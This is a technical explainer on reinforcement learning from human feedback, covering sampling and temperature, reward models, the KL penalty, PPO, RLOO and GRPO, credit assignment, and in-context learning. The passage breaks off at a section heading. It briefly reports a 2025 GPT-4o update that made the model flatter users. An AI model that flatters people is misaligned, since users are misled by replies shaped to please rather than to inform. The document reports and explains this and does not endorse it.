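# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in training and at inference: what it does to a language model's output distribution

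## What happens when a chat model writes a reply?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model so that the replies people prefer become more probable. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A modern model computes these probabilities using billions, sometimes trillions, of numbers called weights. Developers use RLHF to change the weights during training, before the model goes into service. When someone later types a question into a chat product, the model generates a reply by drawing repeatedly at random from the probability distribution that the weights define. The weights stay fixed, so the model doesn't learn from the exchange, and ordinarily the system doesn't calculate a reward at that point.

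RLHF is older than chatbots. In *Lecture 1* of a course based on his RLHF textbook, Nathan Lambert starts with earlier work on game-playing and other agents. He dates the first use on a language model to 2019 and credits InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system, with the three-step recipe behind ChatGPT.

### From a question to a reply

Suppose the user asks for the capital of Australia. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, typically of about a hundred thousand entries. Chat products also insert markers that separate the user's words from the developer's instructions and from the reply. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens.

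The model then runs a single pass of arithmetic over the row. At the end of the pass, a final layer produces one score for every entry in the vocabulary, including all the absurd ones. These scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting in the software that runs the model. With $T = 1$, the formula gives the model's own next-token distribution.

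The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is drawn about three times in ten. It appends the drawn token to the row and passes the longer row through the model, which produces new logits for the next draw. This repeats until the software draws a stop token (a vocabulary entry that marks the end of a reply) or the reply reaches a length limit. Running a trained model in this way is called inference.

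The probability of a whole reply follows from the loop. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a reply of $n$ tokens, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the first token is "Canberra" with probability 0.665, the full stop after it has probability 0.90, and the stop token after that has probability 0.95. The reply "Canberra." then has probability 0.665 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.57. Without the stop token, the product would be the probability that a reply *begins* with "Canberra."

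The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Programmers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, since a computer would soon round the product down to zero. Such small probabilities also mean that a chat model rarely has just one reply to a question. It has an output distribution, which is the probabilities of all possible whole replies, and a user sees one draw from it. The same weights can therefore produce two different answers to the same question.

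### What the decoding settings do

The difference between a model and the procedure that samples from it is easiest to see with temperature. For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

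At temperature 1, the model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" about 245 times in a thousand, and at temperature 0.5 about 117 times. The weights and logits are the same in both columns. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so "Canberra" goes from 2.7 times as likely as "Sydney" to 7.4 times as likely.

However, no positive temperature can make "Sydney" more likely than "Canberra", because dividing every logit by the same positive number preserves their order. Training can reverse that order because it changes the weights that produce the logits. If training had left "Sydney" as the most likely answer, a lower temperature would have made the wrong answer more frequent.

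Temperature is one of several decoding settings. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field, go through the common ones:

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, with no randomness.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from those.
- Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and the middle column above, "Melbourne" drops out and "Canberra" rises to 0.73.
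- Beam search carries several partial replies forward at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, often misses the most probable reply. For example, token A might have probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a reply with probability 0.30, but the best reply starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search finds the more probable reply in many such cases, but it isn't guaranteed to.

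Wang and colleagues describe decoding in general as selecting the most probable sequence, which fits greedy decoding and beam search but not sampling. They also explain why one might not want the most probable reply, since methods that favour high probability tend to produce repetitive, predictable text. Beam search works well for translation and summarisation, where the length of a good output is easy to predict, but less well for dialogue.

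*Course Prereqs*, Lambert's refresher slides for the same course, describes this as "same weights, many ways to pick each token". "Output distribution", without qualification, means the distribution at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded. Any other setting produces a different distribution of replies from the same model, which matters when measuring how varied its answers are.

Users of some recent models can no longer change these sampling settings. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as ignored for that Anthropic model. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message according to which a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. That is one user's report about one interface. Neither restriction implies that the model has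 stopped sampling.

### Where the weights come from

Chat models are trained in stages, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting base model continues text but isn't specifically trained to answer questions. In Lambert's example, the prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's base Llama 3.1 model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a chat model that other developers trained from Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

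Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect example prompts with good replies and train the model to imitate the replies. The training uses the same next-token method as before, except that only the tokens of the reply count towards the error.

In preference training, people compare two replies to the same prompt, though other AI models now do much of this comparing. Developers then adjust the chat model to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. RLHF does this through a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to score any reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

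In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs the tests on a piece of code, so it doesn't require preference data.

The order and proportions of the training stages vary. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the InstructGPT recipe uses roughly 10,000 examples for SFT and tens of thousands of prompts for the later steps, while Tülu 3 uses about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and then some 10,000 prompts for a small RLVR stage. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a long run of RLVR, then went back to SFT, then did more reinforcement learning. By 2026, according to Lambert, the leading chat models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train specialised models separately before combining them into one.

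Every training stage adjusts the same set of weights, so a finished chat model has no separate RLHF component that switches on when a user asks something. The sampling loop works just as it does for a base model.

### Reinforcement learning terms, applied to text

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent in some state takes an action and receives a reward, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. These terms come from robots and games. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) apply them to language models as follows. The state is the prompt plus the reply's tokens so far. The action is the next token, which can be any token in the vocabulary. Taking an action appends that token to the text, so the current state and the action fully determine the next state.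 The policy is the language model.

A language model's policy is its next-token distribution if each token counts as an action, and its output distribution if the whole reply does. These describe the same policy, because multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a reply gives the probability of the reply. Many RLHF implementations treat the whole reply as a single action.

The reward is usually one number for the finished reply, which makes it hard to learn from. If a 500-token reply earns a low score, the score alone doesn't show whether the problem was a false claim in the second sentence or a rude remark at the end. There is also no correct next token to imitate, as there is in SFT. Some systems reduce this difficulty with process reward models, which score intermediate steps of a solution. The next section explains how a single score changes the model's weights.

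One part of the translation holds only within a single reply, because in a live conversation the next state also depends on what the user types back. Clay and colleagues restrict their analysis to tasks with checkable answers partly to avoid this complication. Standard RLHF also avoids it by taking prompts from a fixed dataset, so the model's reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

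RLHF starts from a model that already works, usually the SFT model, and penalises the new policy for straying from a frozen copy of it, the reference model. The penalty needs a measure of distance between two distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Take a prompt with just two possible replies. The reference model $q$ gives each of them probability 0.5, and the trained model $p$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

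$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = 0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ in the example changes it from 0.368 to 0.511, so it is not strictly a distance, and any reported figure depends on which model comes first.

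For real replies, the sum covers more token sequences than any computer could list, so researchers estimate it. They sample replies from the trained model and average the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each reply.

KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, regardless of the cause. In the earlier table, the cooler temperature column has a KL divergence of 0.116 nats measured against the warmer one, even though no training took place between them.

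### Two places to optimise

There are two ways to get higher-scoring replies from a language model. One is training-time optimisation, such as RLHF, DPO or RLVR, which changes the model's weights. The developer bears most of the cost before release, and the model then draws every reply to every user from the altered distribution, without using a reward model.

Inference-time optimisation uses extra computation to choose an output without changing the model's weights. In best-of-n, the simplest case, the model generates several replies and a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This step must be repeated for every request. Without it, the same prompt produces an ordinary sample from the original distribution. Plain sampling is not a form of optimisation, because it does not maximise anything.

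Commercial products now offer extra computation per request as a setting. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 describes a "pro mode" that does more work on a request before returning a single final answer. Developers turn it on by changing one parameter, without switching models, and pay for the additional tokens. The guide doesn't specify whether the extra work goes into longer reasoning, several candidate answers, or both, so we can't conclude from it that pro mode is a search for the highest reward.

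The literature does not always classify methods by whether they change the weights. Wang and colleagues describe inference-stage methods as working without retraining or altering the underlying model, but they include Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites some of a model's weights to change a stored fact. The edit persists for every later prompt, so under the definition used here ROME belongs with the methods that change the model, even though it involves no training run of the usual sort.

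## How does training on human feedback change the model?

RLHF changes a model's weights in a loop. The model writes replies to a batch of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies slightly more probable and low-scoring ones slightly less. The updated model then writes replies to the next batch. A run often takes thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert. People do most of their work, comparing replies, before the loop starts.

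OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the same process for the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process for InstructGPT in far more detail, including most of the settings.

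### Turning comparisons into a score

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine replies from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine yields 36.

The reward model has to extend these choices to replies that nobody has ranked. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces one score for a whole reply instead of one score per vocabulary entry. Developers fit it using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $y_w$ is the reply the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the formula gives the probability of that choice as

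$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of either choice. A gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises the average of

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the comparisons. If the reward model scores the preferred reply 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred reply 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

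The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, so a reward of 2 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example replies averaged zero. Every comparison is also between replies to the same prompt, so the data can't show whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good tax answer.

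OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a test, reward models trained on some contractors' choices correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by those contractors and 69.6% of choices by new ones, which is roughly as well as one contractor predicts another. The score used to train the language model therefore fails to match a person's choice in about three comparisons out of ten.

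### What the training maximises

The loop adjusts the weights to maximise an average score, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model behind:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $D$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts from $D$ and over replies that the current model writes. The first term rewards high scores. The second term, averaged over those replies, is β times the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model.

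The penalty exists because the reward model learned from a tiny sample of possible replies. In *RLHF without RL* (ICLR blog track, 2024), Panchenko points out that the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike that sample, so maximising them without restraint would be unwise. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues call the penalty crucial because models trained without it become less coherent.

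OpenAI used a light penalty for InstructGPT, setting β to 0.02. If the new model makes a reply a thousand times as probable as the reference model did, the penalty lowers that reply's score by 0.02 × ln 1000, or about 0.14. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.14 corresponds to people choosing the higher-scoring reply 53% of the time. The objective therefore permits very large changes in probability in return for small gains in predicted reward. However, the penalty adds up over a long reply. If each of 200 tokens becomes 10% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 190 million times as probable and its score falls by 0.38. DPO is built on a formula for the distribution that maximises this objective. The training loop moves towards that distribution in small steps without ever calculating it.

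### One update, worked by hand

The optimiser can't simply trace the score back through the reply to the weights, because the reply came from random draws. Policy gradient methods get round this. They raise the log-probability of the reply that the model happened to write, in proportion to how much better than expected it scored. As a formula,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

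Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes the reply $y$ more probable. The advantage $A$ is the reply's score, after the KL penalty, minus some expected score. A negative advantage reverses the direction and makes the reply less probable. SFT uses the same gradient, but on replies from a dataset and with the advantage fixed at 1. It therefore gives the model no replies to avoid, a difference that Lambert's RLHF Book also stresses.

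Suppose a model has three possible tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It samples the second token, and the advantage is +1. For a softmax, the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits is $1 - p$ for that token and $-p$ for each of the others, where $p$ is each token's own probability. With a step size of 1, the optimiser adds those amounts to the logits.

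| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after | After, if the advantage were −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Second (sampled) | 0.3 | +0.7 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

One good score nearly doubled the second token's probability. Updates in real training are far smaller, and they need to be, because one score doesn't show that the second token was the best choice. The first token might have scored even higher, but the model didn't sample it. Only the average update over many samples points towards higher reward.

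The example also simplifies training by changing the logits directly. In a real model, training changes the weights, and the same billions of weights produce the logits for every prompt. A step that makes one reply about tax more probable therefore also slightly changes the model's replies about cooking. Developers depend on this spread because most of the prompts users type will not have been in the training set. InstructGPT's training data was over 96% English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The spread also made the model worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests, and OpenAI reduced these declines by mixing in updates on ordinary pre-training text.

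Every update starts from a reply that the model wrote, however far the update's effects spread. Clay and colleagues tested this by training models to produce one film quotation, rewarding only the exact words. A model that already produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned to do it reliably, after 40 steps with no visible progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. A reward for partial matches can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, because the optimiser can reinforce partly correct replies.

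### Better than what?

If every reply to a prompt scored between 9 and 11 and the advantage were just the score, training would strongly push up the probability of every sampled reply, including the worst. The errors cancel over enough samples, since raising one reply's probability lowers the others', but the updates are very noisy. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected score, removes much of that noise. It leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which reply was sampled.

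Sampling several replies to the same prompt and comparing each with the others gives a baseline that takes little compute. Ahmadian and colleagues use REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean score of the other replies from each reply's score. If four replies score 9, 10, 10 and 11, their advantages are −1.33, 0, 0 and +1.33. Comparing replies within one prompt also avoids the problem that scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

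InstructGPT used a more elaborate method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a separate network that learns to predict the final score from an unfinished reply. PPO also addresses another problem. Generating text is expensive, so developers want to take several gradient steps on one batch, but after the first step the batch comes from a slightly outdated model. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the model wrote it, and maximises

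$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, OpenAI's setting for InstructGPT, if a token had probability 0.3 and a positive advantage, raising its probability past 0.36 doesn't increase the objective any further. If the advantage is negative, there is no further gain from lowering the probability below 0.24. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the update still applies in full, because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. Clipping wouldn't have prevented the jump from 0.3 to 0.56 in the worked example, since the ratio is exactly 1 at the first step. It only stops later steps on the same batch from pushing the probability further. Clipping measures change against the model that generated the batch, whereas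 the KL penalty measures change against the reference model from before the run.

Schulman and colleagues tested variants of their method on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The variant with clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

Language models may not need PPO's clipping. In their own RLHF runs, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time, and that turning it off did no meaningful harm. They explain that a robot's policy starts from random weights, while a language model has already been trained extensively, which concentrates probability on a few sensible tokens. In their comparisons, simpler policy gradient methods beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate. They tested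 models of around 7 billion parameters on two datasets, so the results don't establish what works best at the largest scale. They do weaken the case that RLHF requires PPO, which can also require holding four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced by DeepSeek researchers in 2024, drops the value model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a value model is typically as large as the policy, and takes the baseline from a group of replies to the same question instead:

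$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a program marks four answers to a maths problem and only one is right, giving rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer in sixteen is right, its advantage is +3.87, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing except through the KL term. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) deals with this waste by storing samples with nonzero advantages and updating the model only when enough have accumulated.

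### One score for hundreds of tokens

A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. When the optimiser multiplies that sum by a single advantage, it gives every token the same weight. If a reply gets a low score because of one false claim, the update also makes the accurate sentences around that claim less probable.

This still works because tokens recur in many replies. Words like "the" and "is" appear in good and bad replies alike, so the updates to their probabilities roughly cancel, while a false claim appears mainly in low-scoring replies, so the updates against it accumulate. The method therefore needs many sampled replies.

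PPO is designed to assign credit to individual tokens more precisely. It usually applies a KL penalty at each token but adds the reward model's score only at the stop token. The value model predicts the final score at each point in the reply, so a token can receive a lower advantage than its neighbours if the prediction falls after it. But *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that a value model is hard to train when only the last token has a reward. Ahmadian and colleagues varied how much PPO relied on these mid-reply predictions, and got the highest rewards when it used the full outcome instead.

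Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that models drift towards longer answers, a familiar side effect, because training spreads credit equally across a reply's tokens. Standard GRPO divides a reply's advantage by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does. DeepSeek had presented the growing length of its R1 model's answers as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. The arithmetic of the penalty is hard to dispute, but it doesn't rule out that longer reasoning also helps.

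Giving every token equal credit is harder to justify when there are several rewards. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a database query in the right format but reads from a table called "telephone" when the table is actually called "phone". The penalty for the failed query spreads over every token, and the credit for good formatting can outweigh it. The paper proposes running the finished reply through the model twice for each reward, with and without the information used to check it, and assigning that reward mainly to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) weights the tokens using the reward model's own gradients. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026),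 counts 56 core methods for assigning credit published between January 2024 and July 2026, which suggests that researchers don't consider the problem solved.

### Is it really reinforcement learning?

In the general reinforcement learning problem, an action changes the agent's situation, and the agent has to discover which early actions lead to reward later. In a simpler problem called a contextual bandit, the agent sees a context, makes one choice and receives one reward, and the choice has no effect on the next context. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit that presents a random prompt, takes a reply, returns a reward and ends. Researchers in machine translation had earlier treated a whole translated sentence as one choice, and *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) finds no marked difference between their algorithms and RLHF.

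Panchenko concludes that RLHF isn't really online reinforcement learning, for two reasons. First, the model makes a single decision per prompt, so RLHF is at best a contextual bandit. Second, an ordinary agent learns from a world outside itself, but in RLHF the model writes the samples and a frozen reward model scores them, so the loop adds no human judgement beyond the comparisons used to train the reward model. He therefore finds it unsurprising that DPO can pursue the same objective by supervised learning, without sampling from the model.

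I think the information argument is correct but doesn't fully support Panchenko's conclusion. The comparisons may contain all the human information, but a method still has to extract it, and looking at what the current model writes helps. Ahmadian and colleagues accept the bandit description, treating each reply as one action, and still find that RLOO beats DPO on every dataset and model they tried. The argument also holds only if the reward model stays fixed. OpenAI's recipe allowed developers to collect new comparisons on the latest model and fit a new reward model, although most of the InstructGPT data came from the earlier supervised models.

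Samineni and colleagues similarly criticize GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. They simplify its formula to a form of repeated supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model writes answers, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On school maths problems and a number puzzle, this simpler method performed about as well as GRPO. The derivation drops the KL penalty and assumes that clipping never takes effect. Unlike ordinary SFT, their version also samples from the current model and learns from wrong answers. Someone who thinks reinforcement learning is useful because of those two features could accept the derivation and still call the method reinforcement learning.

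*DPO Meets PPO* (2024), by contrast, treats each token as a separate decision with its own reward, on the grounds that language models generate text one token at a time. If all tokens share one advantage, however, the token-level and bandit views produce the same update, because the reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The views differ only when an algorithm gives different tokens different advantages. Lambert accordingly associates the token-level view with PPO and its value model, and the bandit view with RLOO and GRPO, but notes that many GRPO implementations add a separate KL term for each token.

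A contextual bandit is also a special case of reinforcement learning, with episodes one step long, so part of the dispute is about whether to call that special case reinforcement learning. The bandit description is accurate for a single reply scored at the end, but not when the model can run a search or execute code partway through, because the result comes from outside the model and affects what it should do next. Panchenko makes an exception for such cases too.

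### InstructGPT, and recipes since

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (weights), starting from its GPT-3 base models. All three used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, because larger reward models were less stable to train. In the reinforcement learning stage, each model generated 256,000 replies to about 31,000 distinct prompts. The training took 500 rounds of the loop, each with a batch of 512 replies and eight gradient steps.

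Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These comparisons overstate the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT had also been through SFT. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only with SFT about 73% of the time, which is closer to what reinforcement learning added. OpenAI acknowledged that it was training towards the preferences of a specific group, mostly its contractors and researchers, though contractors who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

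Developers have since changed the source of the reward more than the training loop. OpenAI now combines many reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model, and OpenAI partly blames a change in that balance for a 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

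*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) traces the use of AI models for comparing replies back to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues, in which a language model judged replies against a list of human-written principles. It also cites a 2024 comparison in which AI feedback cost a tenth as much as human feedback and produced models that evaluators preferred. People still write the principles, but the reward model learns the judging model's interpretation of them.

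Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the reward model but keeps the policy gradient. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of an answer, preference training mostly shapes its style, and RLVR improves performance where answers can be checked. Reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total computing when DeepSeek trained R1, at 147,000 GPU hours compared with 2.8 million for pre-training the underlying model. Its share has been growing since.

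## Does the model run reinforcement learning while it answers?

In ordinary use, a model doesn't run reinforcement learning while it answers. Reinforcement learning needs a policy, actions sampled from that policy, a reward for those actions, and an update to the policy based on that reward. While a chat model writes a reply, only the policy and the sampled actions are present.

| Part of the loop | During RLHF | During a reply |
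|---|---|---|
| Policy | The model, with weights that change from batch to batch | The model, with fixed weights |
| Sampled actions | Tokens of replies to training prompts | Tokens of the reply the user reads |
| Reward | A score from the reward model | Normally none |
| Update | The optimiser adjusts the weights | None |

Normally, the servers that answer users don't load the reward model, because training has already built the effect of past rewards into the next-token probabilities. They don't run the optimiser either, so even if a server did calculate a score, nothing would use it to change the weights.

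Many chat products log users' ratings of answers. These ratings resemble rewards, but they can affect the model only if the developer uses them in a later training run. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital 245 times in a thousand, as in the earlier example, and a user marks that answer as bad. The next user who asks still has a 245 in a thousand chance of getting "Sydney". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts an improvement as training if user feedback produces it only through a separate offline process. The survey describes freezing a model after deployment as the traditional arrangement and reviews many systems that depart from it, some by updating weights during use.

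### Learning from the prompt

If a model gets Australia's capital wrong and the user replies that it is Canberra, the model will probably give the right answer for the rest of the conversation. Its weights haven't changed, but the correction is now part of the text from which it computes its next-token distribution. In a new conversation the correction is gone, unless the product stores it and inserts it into the prompt again.

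Researchers call this in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI first described it clearly in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They gave the model a task as plain text, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let it continue the text without changing its weights. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 was right about a third of the time with no examples and about four fifths of the time with them. GPT-3 was a base model, so in-context learning doesn't depend on RLHF.

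Whether this counts as learning depends partly on how the word is defined. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes "in-weights" learning, which changes the model's parameters, from "in-context" learning, which changes its behaviour through the text it is given. A change to the weights persists across conversations and affects every user, while a change to the context affects only one conversation.

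### A reasoning model that backtracks

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write out their working before the final answer. The working often contains a failed attempt, a check that finds the mistake, and a fresh start. This is a kind of trial and error, but the model produces all of it by ordinary sampling, and the earlier tokens, including mistakes, help determine the later ones. The model also samples any statement that a result is correct, and that statement can be wrong. It receives no outside score unless the system supplies one, for example by running a program and adding the result to the text.

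The working affects the answer through the usual rules of probability. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a possible stretch of working and $a$ the answer, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of problem immediately 80% of the time and is right in 30% of those cases. The other 20% of the time, it works through the problem, checks the result and is right in 90% of cases. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 42%. If reinforcement learning raises the share of careful working from 20% to 90%, accuracy rises to 84%, even if neither procedure becomes more reliable. The learning happens during training, when those shares change. When the trained model backtracks while answering a user, it is carrying out a procedure that training made likely.

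A prompt can make the same kind of procedure more probable. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. OpenAI had not specifically trained this model for long reasoning. It solved 6% of the puzzles when given a standard request to work step by step, and 47% when told to keep retrying within its working until it had a correct solution. It made these retries in a single pass and received no reward.

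### Algorithm Distillation

A frozen network can come much closer to doing reinforcement learning if its context includes the rewards. The clearest example is Algorithm Distillation, a method Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind built in 2022.

They first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on thousands of separate tasks and saved each agent's entire learning history, from its first clumsy attempts to competent play. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the agent's next action from the history so far. The loss was the usual one for imitation:

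$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \ln P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at time $t$, $o_t$ is its observation, and $h_{t-1}$ is the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The record has to cover several attempts at the task. The original agent improves over those attempts, so a network can predict the agent's later actions well only by predicting some improvement on the earlier ones.

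After training, the researchers froze the network and gave it new tasks with an empty record. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a nine-by-nine grid. It knows its own position and receives a reward of 1 for finding each. The key and door can be placed in 6,561 ways, and the network had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. It explored, applied what it found to later attempts, and reached near-optimal performance on mostly unseen combinations.

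Laskin and colleagues also trained a network on expert play alone, with no record of anyone learning, and in most of their environments it failed to explore or improve. Near-optimal learning also required a context of two to four attempts. In another test, a network trained on records of learning chose among ten options. The better options were odd-numbered in 95% of the training tasks and even-numbered in 95% of the test tasks, yet the network adapted nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned to imitate. A network that had only memorised which options were usually better in training would have done badly.

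All four parts of the loop are present in some form during these tests. The frozen network supplies the policy and the actions, the environment supplies a reward, and the growing record takes the place of an update. It seems fair to call this reinforcement learning in context. But these networks were purpose-built and trained on records of agents that were learning, and the experimenters gave them a reward at every step, which an ordinary chat doesn't include.

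### Do language models learn from scores in the prompt?

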